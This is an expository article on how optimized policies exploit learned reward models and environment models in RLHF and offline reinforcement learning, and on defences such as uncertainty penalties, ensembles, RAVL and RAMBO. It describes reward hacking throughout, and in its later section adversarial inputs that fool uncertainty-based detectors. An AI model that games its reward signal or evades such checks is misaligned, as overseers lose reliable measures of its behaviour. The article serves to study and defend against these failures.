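# Guarding uncertainty estimators against optimization pressure through adversarial and online retraining

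## How a policy can exploit an uncertainty penalty

In reinforcement learning, a program called the policy learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Engineers often can't write the reward as a formula or let the policy practise freely in the real environment, so they train a second model to predict the reward or simulate the environment, and optimize the policy against its predictions. Optimization then tends to steer the policy toward errors that raise its predicted reward. A common safeguard is to estimate how uncertain the learned model is about each input and subtract a penalty from the predicted reward where uncertainty is high. But the uncertainty estimate also has errors, and further optimization can find inputs where the predicted reward is too high and the estimated uncertainty is too low for the penalty to compensate. This second-order exploitation arises both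 when developers train language models on human preferences and when they train policies from recorded data alone.

### Reward models and overoptimization

For language models, the usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern. The developers first fine-tune a language model on human-written answers. They then show people several of the model's answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on these comparisons. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model, now the policy, to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is normally also a language model, but its last layer produces a single number instead of text.

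To turn comparisons into scores, developers generally assume the Bradley–Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics involved, give it in this form, for a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An answer that leads by 1 point should therefore win about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 points about 95%. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)), averaged over the collected pairs, where r̂ is the learned score. The loss is small when r̂ scores the preferred answer well above the other. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. More important here, the loss tests r̂ only on the kinds of answers that people compared, so the scores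 of any other answers are extrapolations.

The learned score is the proxy reward. A developer can optimize it by best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, or by an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in many small steps. Either way the policy comes to produce answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data. Developers therefore usually add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference policy π_ref, typically the fine-tuned model from which training started. The objective becomes

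average of r̂(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. InstructGPT's developers applied it at every token, expressly to mitigate overoptimization.

Overoptimization is continued training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward, the score treated as the truth, stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of human judges. The gold reward first rose with the proxy and later declined. In their experiments, the KL penalty did little to reduce overoptimization. The gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping, although they warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

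The decline in gold reward is harder to explain than it may look, because noise in the proxy does not always cause one. Gao and colleagues consider a toy case in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The expected gold reward then rises with the proxy at the rate Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward adds half a point of expected gold reward, so the expected gold reward grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls. A decline requires noise with a different distribution, or errors that grow as the policy moves away from the data.

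Such falls are still easy to produce. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trains language models on rewards from grading rubrics, the gold score of a medical run peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The effect does not depend on having a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same rise and fall when developers fit the policy directly to preferences.

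In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of why the KL penalty is a weak guard. For a single answer, the penalty is proportional to log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). If the policy samples a bad answer that it rarely gives, the ratio may be close to or below one, making the penalty slight or even negative. If the reward model has overrated that answer, training will reinforce it. The KL term measures only distance from the reference policy, so it contains no information about where the reward model is reliable.

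### The same problem in learned environments

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on a fixed dataset of recorded interactions, which suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where experiments are dangerous. In the model-based variant, engineers fit a dynamics model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the policy trains in that model. The developer may know the reward exactly, but the model can still mispredict what an action will lead to. A policy may, for instance, find an action that leads to a high-reward state in the simulation but to a crash in reality. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) traces this problem, known as model exploitation, to the dataset's coverage, since the model cannot be expected to be accurate in states the data do not cover. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy would visit such a state,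 fail, and so supply the data needed to correct the model, but an offline policy cannot collect new data.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a learned model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that over the set of all policies, including those that change with time, every learned model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does, or either the model or the environment rates them all the same. It also shows that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as one of a faulty reward function, which is some justification for treating the two settings together. However, the exploitability theorem only proves that a misranked pair exists. Actual training runs may never come near that pair, so practical defences are still possible.

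### Subtracting the uncertainty

The most common of these defences replaces the predicted reward with a penalized score,

penalized score = r̂ − λu

where u is the estimated uncertainty at that input and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as the generic form for offline work. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, supplied an argument for it. Suppose that at every state and action u is at least as large as the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state. They call such a u an admissible error estimator. With a suitable λ, the return that any policy earns in the penalized model is then a lower bound on its return in the real environment. A policy that scores well under the penalty must really be good. Optimizing a deliberately low estimate in this way is called pessimism.

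The guarantee requires that u not understate the model's error at any state or action, and no available estimator meets that condition. Yu and colleagues train an ensemble of dynamics models for the same task. Each predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and u is the largest of the predicted standard deviations. They concede that this estimator lacks theoretical guarantees, and they advise a larger λ if u understates the true error. On a simulated task in which a four-legged robot had to run in a direction absent from the data, the penalized method's average return was about 2,531, against 14 for the unpenalized method they had built on. On one of their standard benchmarks, though, the penalized method did clearly worse than the unpenalized one.

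MOReL uses a hard threshold instead of a graded penalty. A detector classifies state-action pairs as known or unknown, and any unknown pair sends the simulated policy to a terminal state with a large negative reward. The method still relies on an accurate detector, because a region wrongly classified as known carries no penalty.

For reward models the usual u is the standard deviation of the scores across an ensemble, as in the work of Zhai and colleagues. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) gives the spread of ensemble predictions as the typical choice in offline reinforcement learning too. (Some methods compute u from the features in a single reward model's last layer.) Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, build their ensemble by training five reward models on identical data with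 different random seeds. They compare three rules for combining the scores:

- Mean aggregation takes the average.
- Worst-case aggregation takes the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted aggregation takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

Suppose four members score a response at 3 and a faulty fifth scores it at 8. The mean is 4, so the faulty member has raised the score by one point. Coste and colleagues therefore do not count mean aggregation as conservative, and *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a policy that maximizes the mean quickly finds responses that only some members overrate. Worst-case aggregation gives 3, which is right if the other four members are right. The variance is 4, so uncertainty weighting with λ = 0.5 gives 2, which is lower than any member's score.

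*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) shows that the three rules are limits or approximations of one expression, −β log E[e^(−r/β)], where the average runs over the possible rewards of a response. The expression approaches the mean reward as β grows very large and the lowest possible reward as β shrinks to zero. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals their mean minus 1/(2β) times their variance. Choosing a rule therefore means assuming something about the shape of the reward model's uncertainty. Mean aggregation assumes that the uncertainty does not matter. The other two rules help only as far as the spread of the ensemble tracks the real uncertainty, and with five members the variance estimate alone has a relative error of about 71%.

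### What the penalty leaves open

Let r be the true reward of a response and write the proxy as r̂ = r + e, so that a positive e is an overestimate. Then

penalized score = r + e − λu

The penalized score overstates the true reward r exactly where the overestimate e exceeds the penalty λu. An optimizer given only the total treats a gain in e − λu the same as an equal gain in r. The penalty stops a policy from benefiting from overestimates smaller than λu, but the policy can still benefit from larger ones, and it can now also raise its score by lowering u, whether or not the response improves.

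It is easy to say how much harm this can do. Let y* be the truly best response and ŷ the one with the highest penalized score. Since ŷ scores at least as high as y*,

r(y*) − r(ŷ) ≤ [e(ŷ) − λu(ŷ)] − [e(y*) − λu(y*)]

The loss in true reward is at most the difference in uncancelled error between the two responses. If that error were the same for every response, it would do no damage, however large it was. The danger is a response whose uncancelled error is much higher than that of the good responses, and a search for high scores tends to find such responses.

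An example with three responses and λ = 1 shows the mechanism.

| Response | True reward r | Proxy r̂ | Error e | Uncertainty u | Penalized score | e − λu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Without a penalty, the optimizer picks B, which has the highest proxy reward. The ensemble members disagree strongly about B, so the penalty lowers its score by 3 points. The penalized score still overstates B's true reward by half a point, but it is no longer the highest, and the optimizer picks C instead. The reward model is almost as wrong about C as about B, but the estimator assigns C an uncertainty of only 0.3. The optimizer misses the best response, A, both times, and in this example the penalty lowers the true reward from 0.5 for B to 0.2 for C.

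A heavier penalty is a poor remedy because a weight large enough to exclude C also excludes good responses that are slightly unfamiliar. The optimizer picks B when λ is below about 0.19, C when it is between 0.19 and 15, and A when it is above 15. Above λ = 11, the penalized score of C no longer overstates its true reward, but C still wins until λ reaches 15 because the penalty also lowers A's score. At λ = 16, a fourth response with a true reward of 3.0, a correct proxy score and an uncertainty of 0.5 would lose to A by almost 4 points.

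The other aggregation rules do no better. Subtracting the variance lowers C's score by only 0.09. Taking the lowest of the five scores still ranks C above A and B. If five scores average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, none can be lower than 2.9, while the lowest score is at most 2.0 for A and 2.5 for B.

An ensemble can agree on a response like C because its members share their data, their architecture and usually the pretrained model from which they started. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this exact. Write the error of member j as c + dⱼ, where c is common to all J members and the dⱼ are independent of c and of one another. Then

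variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(d) / J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1) / J) · Var(d)

The common error c is missing from the second line. Adding members shrinks the individual part of the error but leaves the common part unchanged. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the members' scores can recover c without outside information or further assumptions. If the true quality of some responses were lower and every member's error on them were higher by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. When five reward models score C at around 3.5, their scores alone can't show whether its true quality is 3.5 or 0.2.

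Searching more candidates makes the problem worse, but slowly. When an optimizer picks the best of K candidates by their average score, and the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overstatement of the winner's score by a term that grows as the square root of log K. This term doubles when K goes from 10 to 10,000. The bound extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores, as policy training does, only if the error tails stay that light given everything the search has already found, a condition that second-order exploitation can break.

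Three kinds of defence would deal with C differently. The first changes the model that the policy optimizes. *RAMBO-RL* (2022), for example, adversarially modifies a learned dynamics model so that it becomes pessimistic about the policy in training, which could lower C's score without estimating u. The second changes the data. Developers repeatedly sample from the updated policy, collect new human feedback on its outputs and refit the reward model, a process that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes in its account of RLHF. Once the training set includes human comparisons of C with A, the loss can correct the error of 3.3. The third leaves the score unchanged and adds a judge whose verdicts are never used as a training reward. This judge can supply outside information that the ensemble lacks, provided that it does not share the ensemble's error, but it does not stop the policy from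 reaching C.

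## How uncertainty estimates hold up under optimization

In theory, it is easy to construct a response that every ensemble member overrates. Experimental results vary on how readily real optimizers find one, depending on how the members differ, how hard the optimizer searches and who judges the outcome.

### Ensembles of reward models

Early evidence was encouraging. In 2023 Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the gold reward and had it label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the dataset they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models. All five started from the same pretrained language model, so they differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data, both set by the random seed.

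The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is about log n − (n − 1)/n, so the search reached 8.4 nats. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted aggregation caused no overoptimization in that range, but the plain mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With clean labels, the final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and with noisy labels it was up to about 75% higher.

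Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, both conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. When the policy overoptimizes against the worst-case rule, the lowest of the five scores rises while the gold reward falls, so all five ensemble members must increasingly overrate the policy's answers.

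Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more negative conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per size and task. This let them compare "pretrain ensembles", whose five members come from different pretraining runs, with "finetune ensembles", whose members share a pretraining run and differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

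The 25 models were almost equally accurate on test data like the training data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. An ensemble can exploit such differences, and there are more of them in pretrain ensembles, whose members come from different pretraining runs, than in finetune ensembles. In best-of-n selection of summaries, a larger reward model scored the pretrain ensemble's choice above the unoptimized policy's output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble's choice and 85.3% for the average single model's. These ensembles used the mean score, and subtracting the standard deviation made little difference.

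Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further. The larger reward model's score then fell in many runs with finetune ensembles, but with pretrain ensembles it fell only when the members were the smallest size. A different language model, which had never seen the preference data, judged the outputs of policies trained with the largest reward models. Its judgments showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's scores did.

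Some faults persisted even in pretrain ensembles. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share was about 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble itself. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Policies trained for factual consistency learned to write short summaries that left out numbers.

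Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by noting that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but understate it far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The curves for lists and length come from policies trained on the mean score, so they don't show whether penalizing disagreement would have helped. A penalty might have slowed the spread of lists, since only three members pushed the policy to that level. There was less disagreement to penalize on length, which grew substantially under every member.

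The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues used the same model to label the training data and judge the results, so its systematic biases could not count as errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for the dialogue and summary tasks, and examined the outputs themselves. Both studies found that ensembles help, and that reinforcement learning reveals errors that best-of-n sampling does not.

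### What a larger ensemble converges to

Adding members leaves a shared error in the average score unchanged. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the counterpart for the policy trained on that score. They start from the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty of weight τ:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Errors in the reward therefore act exponentially. Suppose a reward model overrates one response by 3.3 points and scores another correctly. Compared with the policy that is optimal for the gold reward, the odds of the first response against the second rise by a factor of e^(3.3/τ). That is about 27 when τ is 1 and about 735 when τ is 0.5.

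The theorem treats the members r₁, …, rₙ as independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated runs of one training procedure, and assumes that all rewards are bounded. Let r̄ be the average score over infinitely many draws. The argument has two steps:

1. The mean of n members approaches r̄, and the typical distance between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
2. For any two reward functions, the gap in expected gold reward between their optimal policies is at most a constant times the distance between the functions, measured on the reference policy's responses.

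Together these imply that the expected gold reward of the ensemble's policy converges at a rate of 1/√n to that of the policy optimal for r̄. If r̄ equals the gold reward, that limit is the highest expected gold reward any policy can achieve. If the members share a bias, r̄ contains it, and a larger ensemble only brings the policy's expected gold reward closer to that of the biased policy.

The bound can be loose despite this rate, because the constant in the second step can be as large as e^(2M/τ)/τ, where M is the largest absolute reward. With M = 1, this is about 7.4 when τ is 1, but nearly 5 billion when τ is 0.1. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about an ensemble of five when the KL penalty is weak. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments with ensembles.

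Their theorem concerns the mean score, but subtracting the members' disagreement would not remove a shared bias either. Changing how the members are made may help, because it can change r̄. A finetune ensemble averages over fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model, so it keeps that model's quirks. A pretrain ensemble averages over some of those quirks too. According to a formula from Afrin and Shihab, if J members have errors of equal variance with an average correlation ρ, their mean is as precise as that of J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. At ρ = 0.5, the mean of five members is as precise as that of 1.67 independent ones, and adding more members cannot raise that number above two.

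### Prediction error as a penalty

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. It adapts random network distillation, a technique originally developed to make reinforcement learning agents explore. The technique uses a network with fixed random weights, which turns each input into a list of numbers, and a second network that learns to predict those numbers. The second network predicts well on inputs like those it trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. An exploring agent earns a bonus for high error, but Yu and colleagues subtract the error from the reward.

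They also replace the random network with the reward model itself. Their predictor learns to reproduce the features that one layer of the reward model computes for the language model's answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The squared prediction error is the uncertainty u. At test time they draw up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model and keep the one with the highest penalized score. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples, followed by the percentage at 512.

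| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the decline and raises the peak. It also reduces the decline on the other two sets, although the predictor never trained on their questions. Accuracy depends heavily on which features the predictor learns to reproduce. The best accuracy at 512 samples on GSM8K was 81.0% with the reward model's features as the target, but 74.9% with a random network as the target. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but led to worse selections, apparently because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well.

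On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical answer using the penalty alone worked better than using the reward model, with or without the penalty. Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required final line.

The optimization pressure in this study was modest. By the best-of-n formula, 512 samples correspond to about 5.2 nats, compared with 8.4 for Coste and colleagues. More importantly, every candidate came from a fixed language model, and the predictor had learned from that model's answers. No policy was trained against the penalized score, so only the choice among 512 candidates favoured wrong answers with a low prediction error. Yu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear case, that their method's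 advantage over plain best-of-N grows at least as fast as √log N, but they again assume a fixed source of answers. Their results are good evidence that the penalty catches ordinary reward hacking, but weak evidence that it would survive second-order exploitation.

### Penalties on environment models

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy trains against the penalized score. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested how well six common uncertainty penalties track the real error of a learned dynamics model, using D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots. To obtain realistic errors, they trained policies in the model without any penalty and kept the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones. They then replayed the model's states and actions in the true simulator and measured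 the error in each predicted next state.

The standard deviation across the ensemble was among the best estimators. For policies that had exploited the model, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.79 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 0.61 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. On HalfCheetah data that other policies had collected in the real environment, the correlation was 0.82, so the estimate was less informative where a policy had exploited the model. The penalty used in MOPO did slightly worse on the exploiting policies, with correlations of 0.73 on Hopper and 0.58 on HalfCheetah.

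Lu and colleagues also tested the penalties as detectors, scoring them by the area under a detection curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ensemble's standard deviation scored 0.90 at detecting the 10% of steps with the largest dynamics error, but only 0.79 at detecting the 10% farthest from the training data. The penalties could indicate high certainty for states far from anything in the dataset. One known cause is that a neural network may map very different inputs to nearly the same internal features.

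A dynamics model may predict correctly far from the data, so high certainty there is not always a mistake. Lu and colleagues suggest that offline policies benefit from such correct predictions. But MOPO's guarantee requires that u never understate the error, and a rank correlation of 0.79 is compatible with many cases where it does. The policies in this test had trained without a penalty, so nothing had steered them toward those cases. The correlation could be lower for a policy that trains against the penalty.

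Lu and colleagues simulated runs of 20 steps with an automatically adjusted penalty, and their average score was 43% higher than MOPO's. This went against the common advice to keep simulated runs short, at most five steps in MOPO, to stop errors from accumulating.

### States at the edge of reach

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that, on the standard benchmarks, most of what researchers had attributed to errors in the dynamics model comes from cutting the simulated runs short. This would explain why longer runs help.

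Most of these methods learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Training repeatedly applies the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a discount slightly below one. The trouble then develops as follows:

1. Training starts each simulated run, or rollout, from a state in the dataset and stops it after k steps.
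2. Some states are so far from the dataset that no policy can reach them before step k. They appear in the training data as a next state s′, but never as a starting state s.
3. The update uses the values of these edge-of-reach states to compute other values, but never corrects them. They can be wrong by any amount.
4. The policy prefers actions with high values. It therefore moves toward edge-of-reach states whose values happen to be too high, and the updates pass the overestimate back to earlier states.
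5. As the policy visits such states more often, the estimated values grow without limit and performance collapses.

Discounting barely shrinks an overestimate as it propagates back through a short rollout. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate at the end of a five-step rollout keeps 95% of its size at the start.

To test the diagnosis, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. If model error were the only problem, performance should have improved. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every penalty becomes zero and all the penalty methods become the same algorithm. The table compares MOBILE, the leading penalty method at the time, with Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), the remedy Sims and colleagues propose. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

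| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Any penalty method, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |

The penalty methods collapsed on Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged walker, but mostly not on HalfCheetah. Two further checks support the explanation. When the method ran with a learned model and no penalty, the estimated values grew so large that only predicted rewards of around 100 million per step could explain them. The model's predicted rewards stayed below 10 and did not exceed the true ones. In a simple two-dimensional environment with exact dynamics, training failed in the same way. Sims and colleagues fixed the problem completely by inserting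 the correct values at the edge-of-reach states, which changed only 0.4% of the states.

RAVL moves the pessimism from the dynamics model to the value function. It trains several value functions Q₁, …, Q_N and uses the lowest of their estimates in the update:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ · minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

Training brings the value functions closer together at the states it updates. It doesn't update edge-of-reach states, so the functions tend to disagree there, which makes their minimum low. An extra loss term keeps the functions diverse. RAVL doesn't need an estimate of dynamics uncertainty, so it still works when that uncertainty is zero. With learned models, it performs about as well as MOBILE.

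Sims and colleagues find that the older penalties correlate with the disagreement among RAVL's value functions, which may explain why those penalties worked at all. Dynamics uncertainty tends to rise with distance from the dataset, and edge-of-reach states are also far from it. A penalty meant for model errors therefore also discourages the policy from going to states with untrained values. Sims and colleagues expect the adversarial method RAMBO to fail in the same way when the model is accurate.

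This diagnosis comes from benchmarks where, as Sims and colleagues note, the learned models are highly accurate and leave little model error to exploit. Where models are poor, both problems may occur together, and RAVL does not correct a dynamics model that wrongly predicts a high reward. RAVL also relies on disagreement within an ensemble, so it would miss an overestimate that all the value functions share. Still, a penalty's good benchmark score no longer shows that it prevents model exploitation, and a collapse does not show that a policy has found errors with low estimated uncertainty.

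Later work on long rollouts supports the diagnosis. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty and typically simulate 64 to 512 steps. In a rollout of H steps, the value of the final state has weight γ^H in the estimate, which at γ = 0.99 is 0.95 after five steps and about 0.13 after 200. Their method matched leading conservative algorithms across 33 datasets, while versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values.

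Ni and colleagues also show that a penalty can keep an agent from choosing the better option. In a toy problem with two options, the dataset covers only one, which gives a reward half the time. An agent with a heavy penalty always chooses this familiar option, even when the other has a higher average reward. Without the penalty, the agent briefly tries the unfamiliar option and then settles on the better one. Their full method still uses uncertainty estimates, however. It stops a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold, so a large model error with little disagreement would not stop the rollout.

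### Inputs that lower the estimated uncertainty

None of these studies searched directly for inputs with deceptively low uncertainty, but research on image classifiers has, and it shows that such inputs are easy to find. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case. One defence used the variation among a network's randomized predictions to detect manipulated images, and it caught 96% of them. A later attack, optimized to lower that variation while also causing a wrong classification, evaded the detector 98% of the time.

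Ledda and colleagues made small changes to images solely to lower the estimated uncertainty. Ensembles of five networks were the least robust of the estimators they tested. The variance of their predictions fell to about a hundredth of what remained for networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. When familiar and unfamiliar images were mixed, changing the unfamiliar ones could make the estimators rate them as more certain than the familiar ones. Ledda and colleagues suggest that larger ensembles might be more robust, but did not test this.

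Eisenstein and colleagues suggested looking for estimators that explicitly represent distance from the training data, but such estimators are vulnerable too. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested them on pictures of house numbers, which a good estimator should reject as unfamiliar. SNGP, which is designed to become less certain with distance from the data, rejected 90% of the unaltered pictures but only 2% after small adversarial changes. For DUQ, which measures how far an input lies from the typical features of each class, the rate fell from 100% to 72% after small changes and to 4% after larger ones. The most robust method on one pair of datasets could be among the weakest on another.

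These attacks had advantages that a policy in training usually lacks. The researchers could inspect the whole estimator and adjust every pixel by a tiny amount, whereas a language model trained with PPO receives only a score for each complete answer. The classifier results therefore show that inputs with misleadingly low uncertainty exist close to ordinary ones, but not how quickly a policy would find them. However, a policy's outputs don't have to stay close to an original, as the altered images did.

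Zeng and colleagues also tested ensembles whose members had trained on manipulated images. The better of two versions rejected 98% of the unaltered house numbers, 90% after small changes, and 70% after changes about four times as large. Zeng and colleagues used a weaker attack on the ensembles than on the other estimators, so these figures may overstate how well the ensembles resist attack.

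## RAMBO: training the environment model against the policy

A penalty based on ensemble disagreement fails where the ensemble members share an error. Another approach drops the uncertainty estimate and trains the environment model to be pessimistic. The model learns to lower the policy's return while staying consistent with the recorded data, and the policy learns to raise its return in that model. Uehara and Sun developed the theory in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021), and *RAMBO-RL* turned it into a practical algorithm a year later.

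### The worst model that fits the data

Uehara and Sun start from the maximum-likelihood fit T̂, the dynamics model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. They then consider every candidate model that stays close to T̂ on the dataset, and look for the policy that does best in the worst of these candidates:

choose π to maximize min V_T(π), with the minimum over all T in the set M_D

Here V_T(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π in model T. A candidate T belongs to M_D if

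average over the dataset of TV(T̂(·|s, a), T(·|s, a))² ≤ ξ

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1, and ξ controls how much deviation the set allows. The average covers only recorded states and actions, so the constraint does not directly limit predictions for any others.

Suppose a policy chooses once between actions A and B, with rewards between 0 and 10. The dataset contains only action A, which gives a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 5. The fitted model extrapolates that B always gives 10. Let ξ be 0.0001.

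| Action | Share of records | Worth in the fitted model | Lowest worth the constraint allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 5 | 4.9 |
| B | 0% | 10 | 0 |

For A, the squared distance can be at most 0.0001, so the adversarial model can move at most 0.01 of probability from the good outcome to the bad one. For B, it can move all of the good outcome's probability. The policy therefore chooses A, although the fitted model rates B twice as high.

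Coverage is a matter of degree. If 1% of the records were of B and all of them paid 10, the adversarial model could shift at most 0.1 of the probability of B's outcomes, because 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. B would be worth at least 9, so the policy would still choose it. Uehara and Sun set ξ in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded transitions, so the number of records of B matters more than their share.

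In the original case, B would still rank first under an ensemble penalty if all five members extrapolated that its reward was about 10. In the maximin problem, B's ranking depends only on whether some candidate model fits the records of A and predicts a low reward for B, so the members' agreement doesn't matter.

### What the guarantee requires

Write V(π) for the true return of a policy and L(π) for its lowest return in the set M_D. If the true dynamics belong to the set, L(π) cannot exceed V(π) for any policy. Now let π̂ be the solution of the maximin problem and π* any policy to compare it with. The argument is short:

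1. V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂), because L is a lower bound.
2. L(π̂) ≥ L(π*), because π̂ has the highest L of all policies.
3. Therefore V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*).

The right-hand side depends only on π*. The fitted model's overestimates of other policies don't matter because the lower bound already accounts for them. If an uncertainty penalty is sometimes too small, the loss also includes any error in the chosen policy's estimated value that the penalty doesn't cancel. Second-order exploitation adds to the loss through this remaining error.

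Uehara and Sun turn this into a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. For a class of |M| candidate models, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ c · (1 − γ)⁻² · √(C · ln(c′|M|/δ) / n)

where c and c′ are constants and γ is the discount. The coefficient C measures how well the dataset covers π*. To compute it, one takes each candidate model's squared error on the states and actions that π* visits, divides by its squared error on those in the dataset, and keeps the largest ratio. For a policy that chooses B, some candidate may be perfect on the records and wrong about B. C is then infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee against that policy, even if B really does pay 10.

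The result requires only partial coverage, meaning the dataset has to cover one good policy, whereas many earlier guarantees required it to cover every policy. The result also doesn't need MOPO's condition that the uncertainty estimate never understate the error. It only requires the true dynamics to lie in the set, which holds with high probability if the model class contains them and ξ is the right size.

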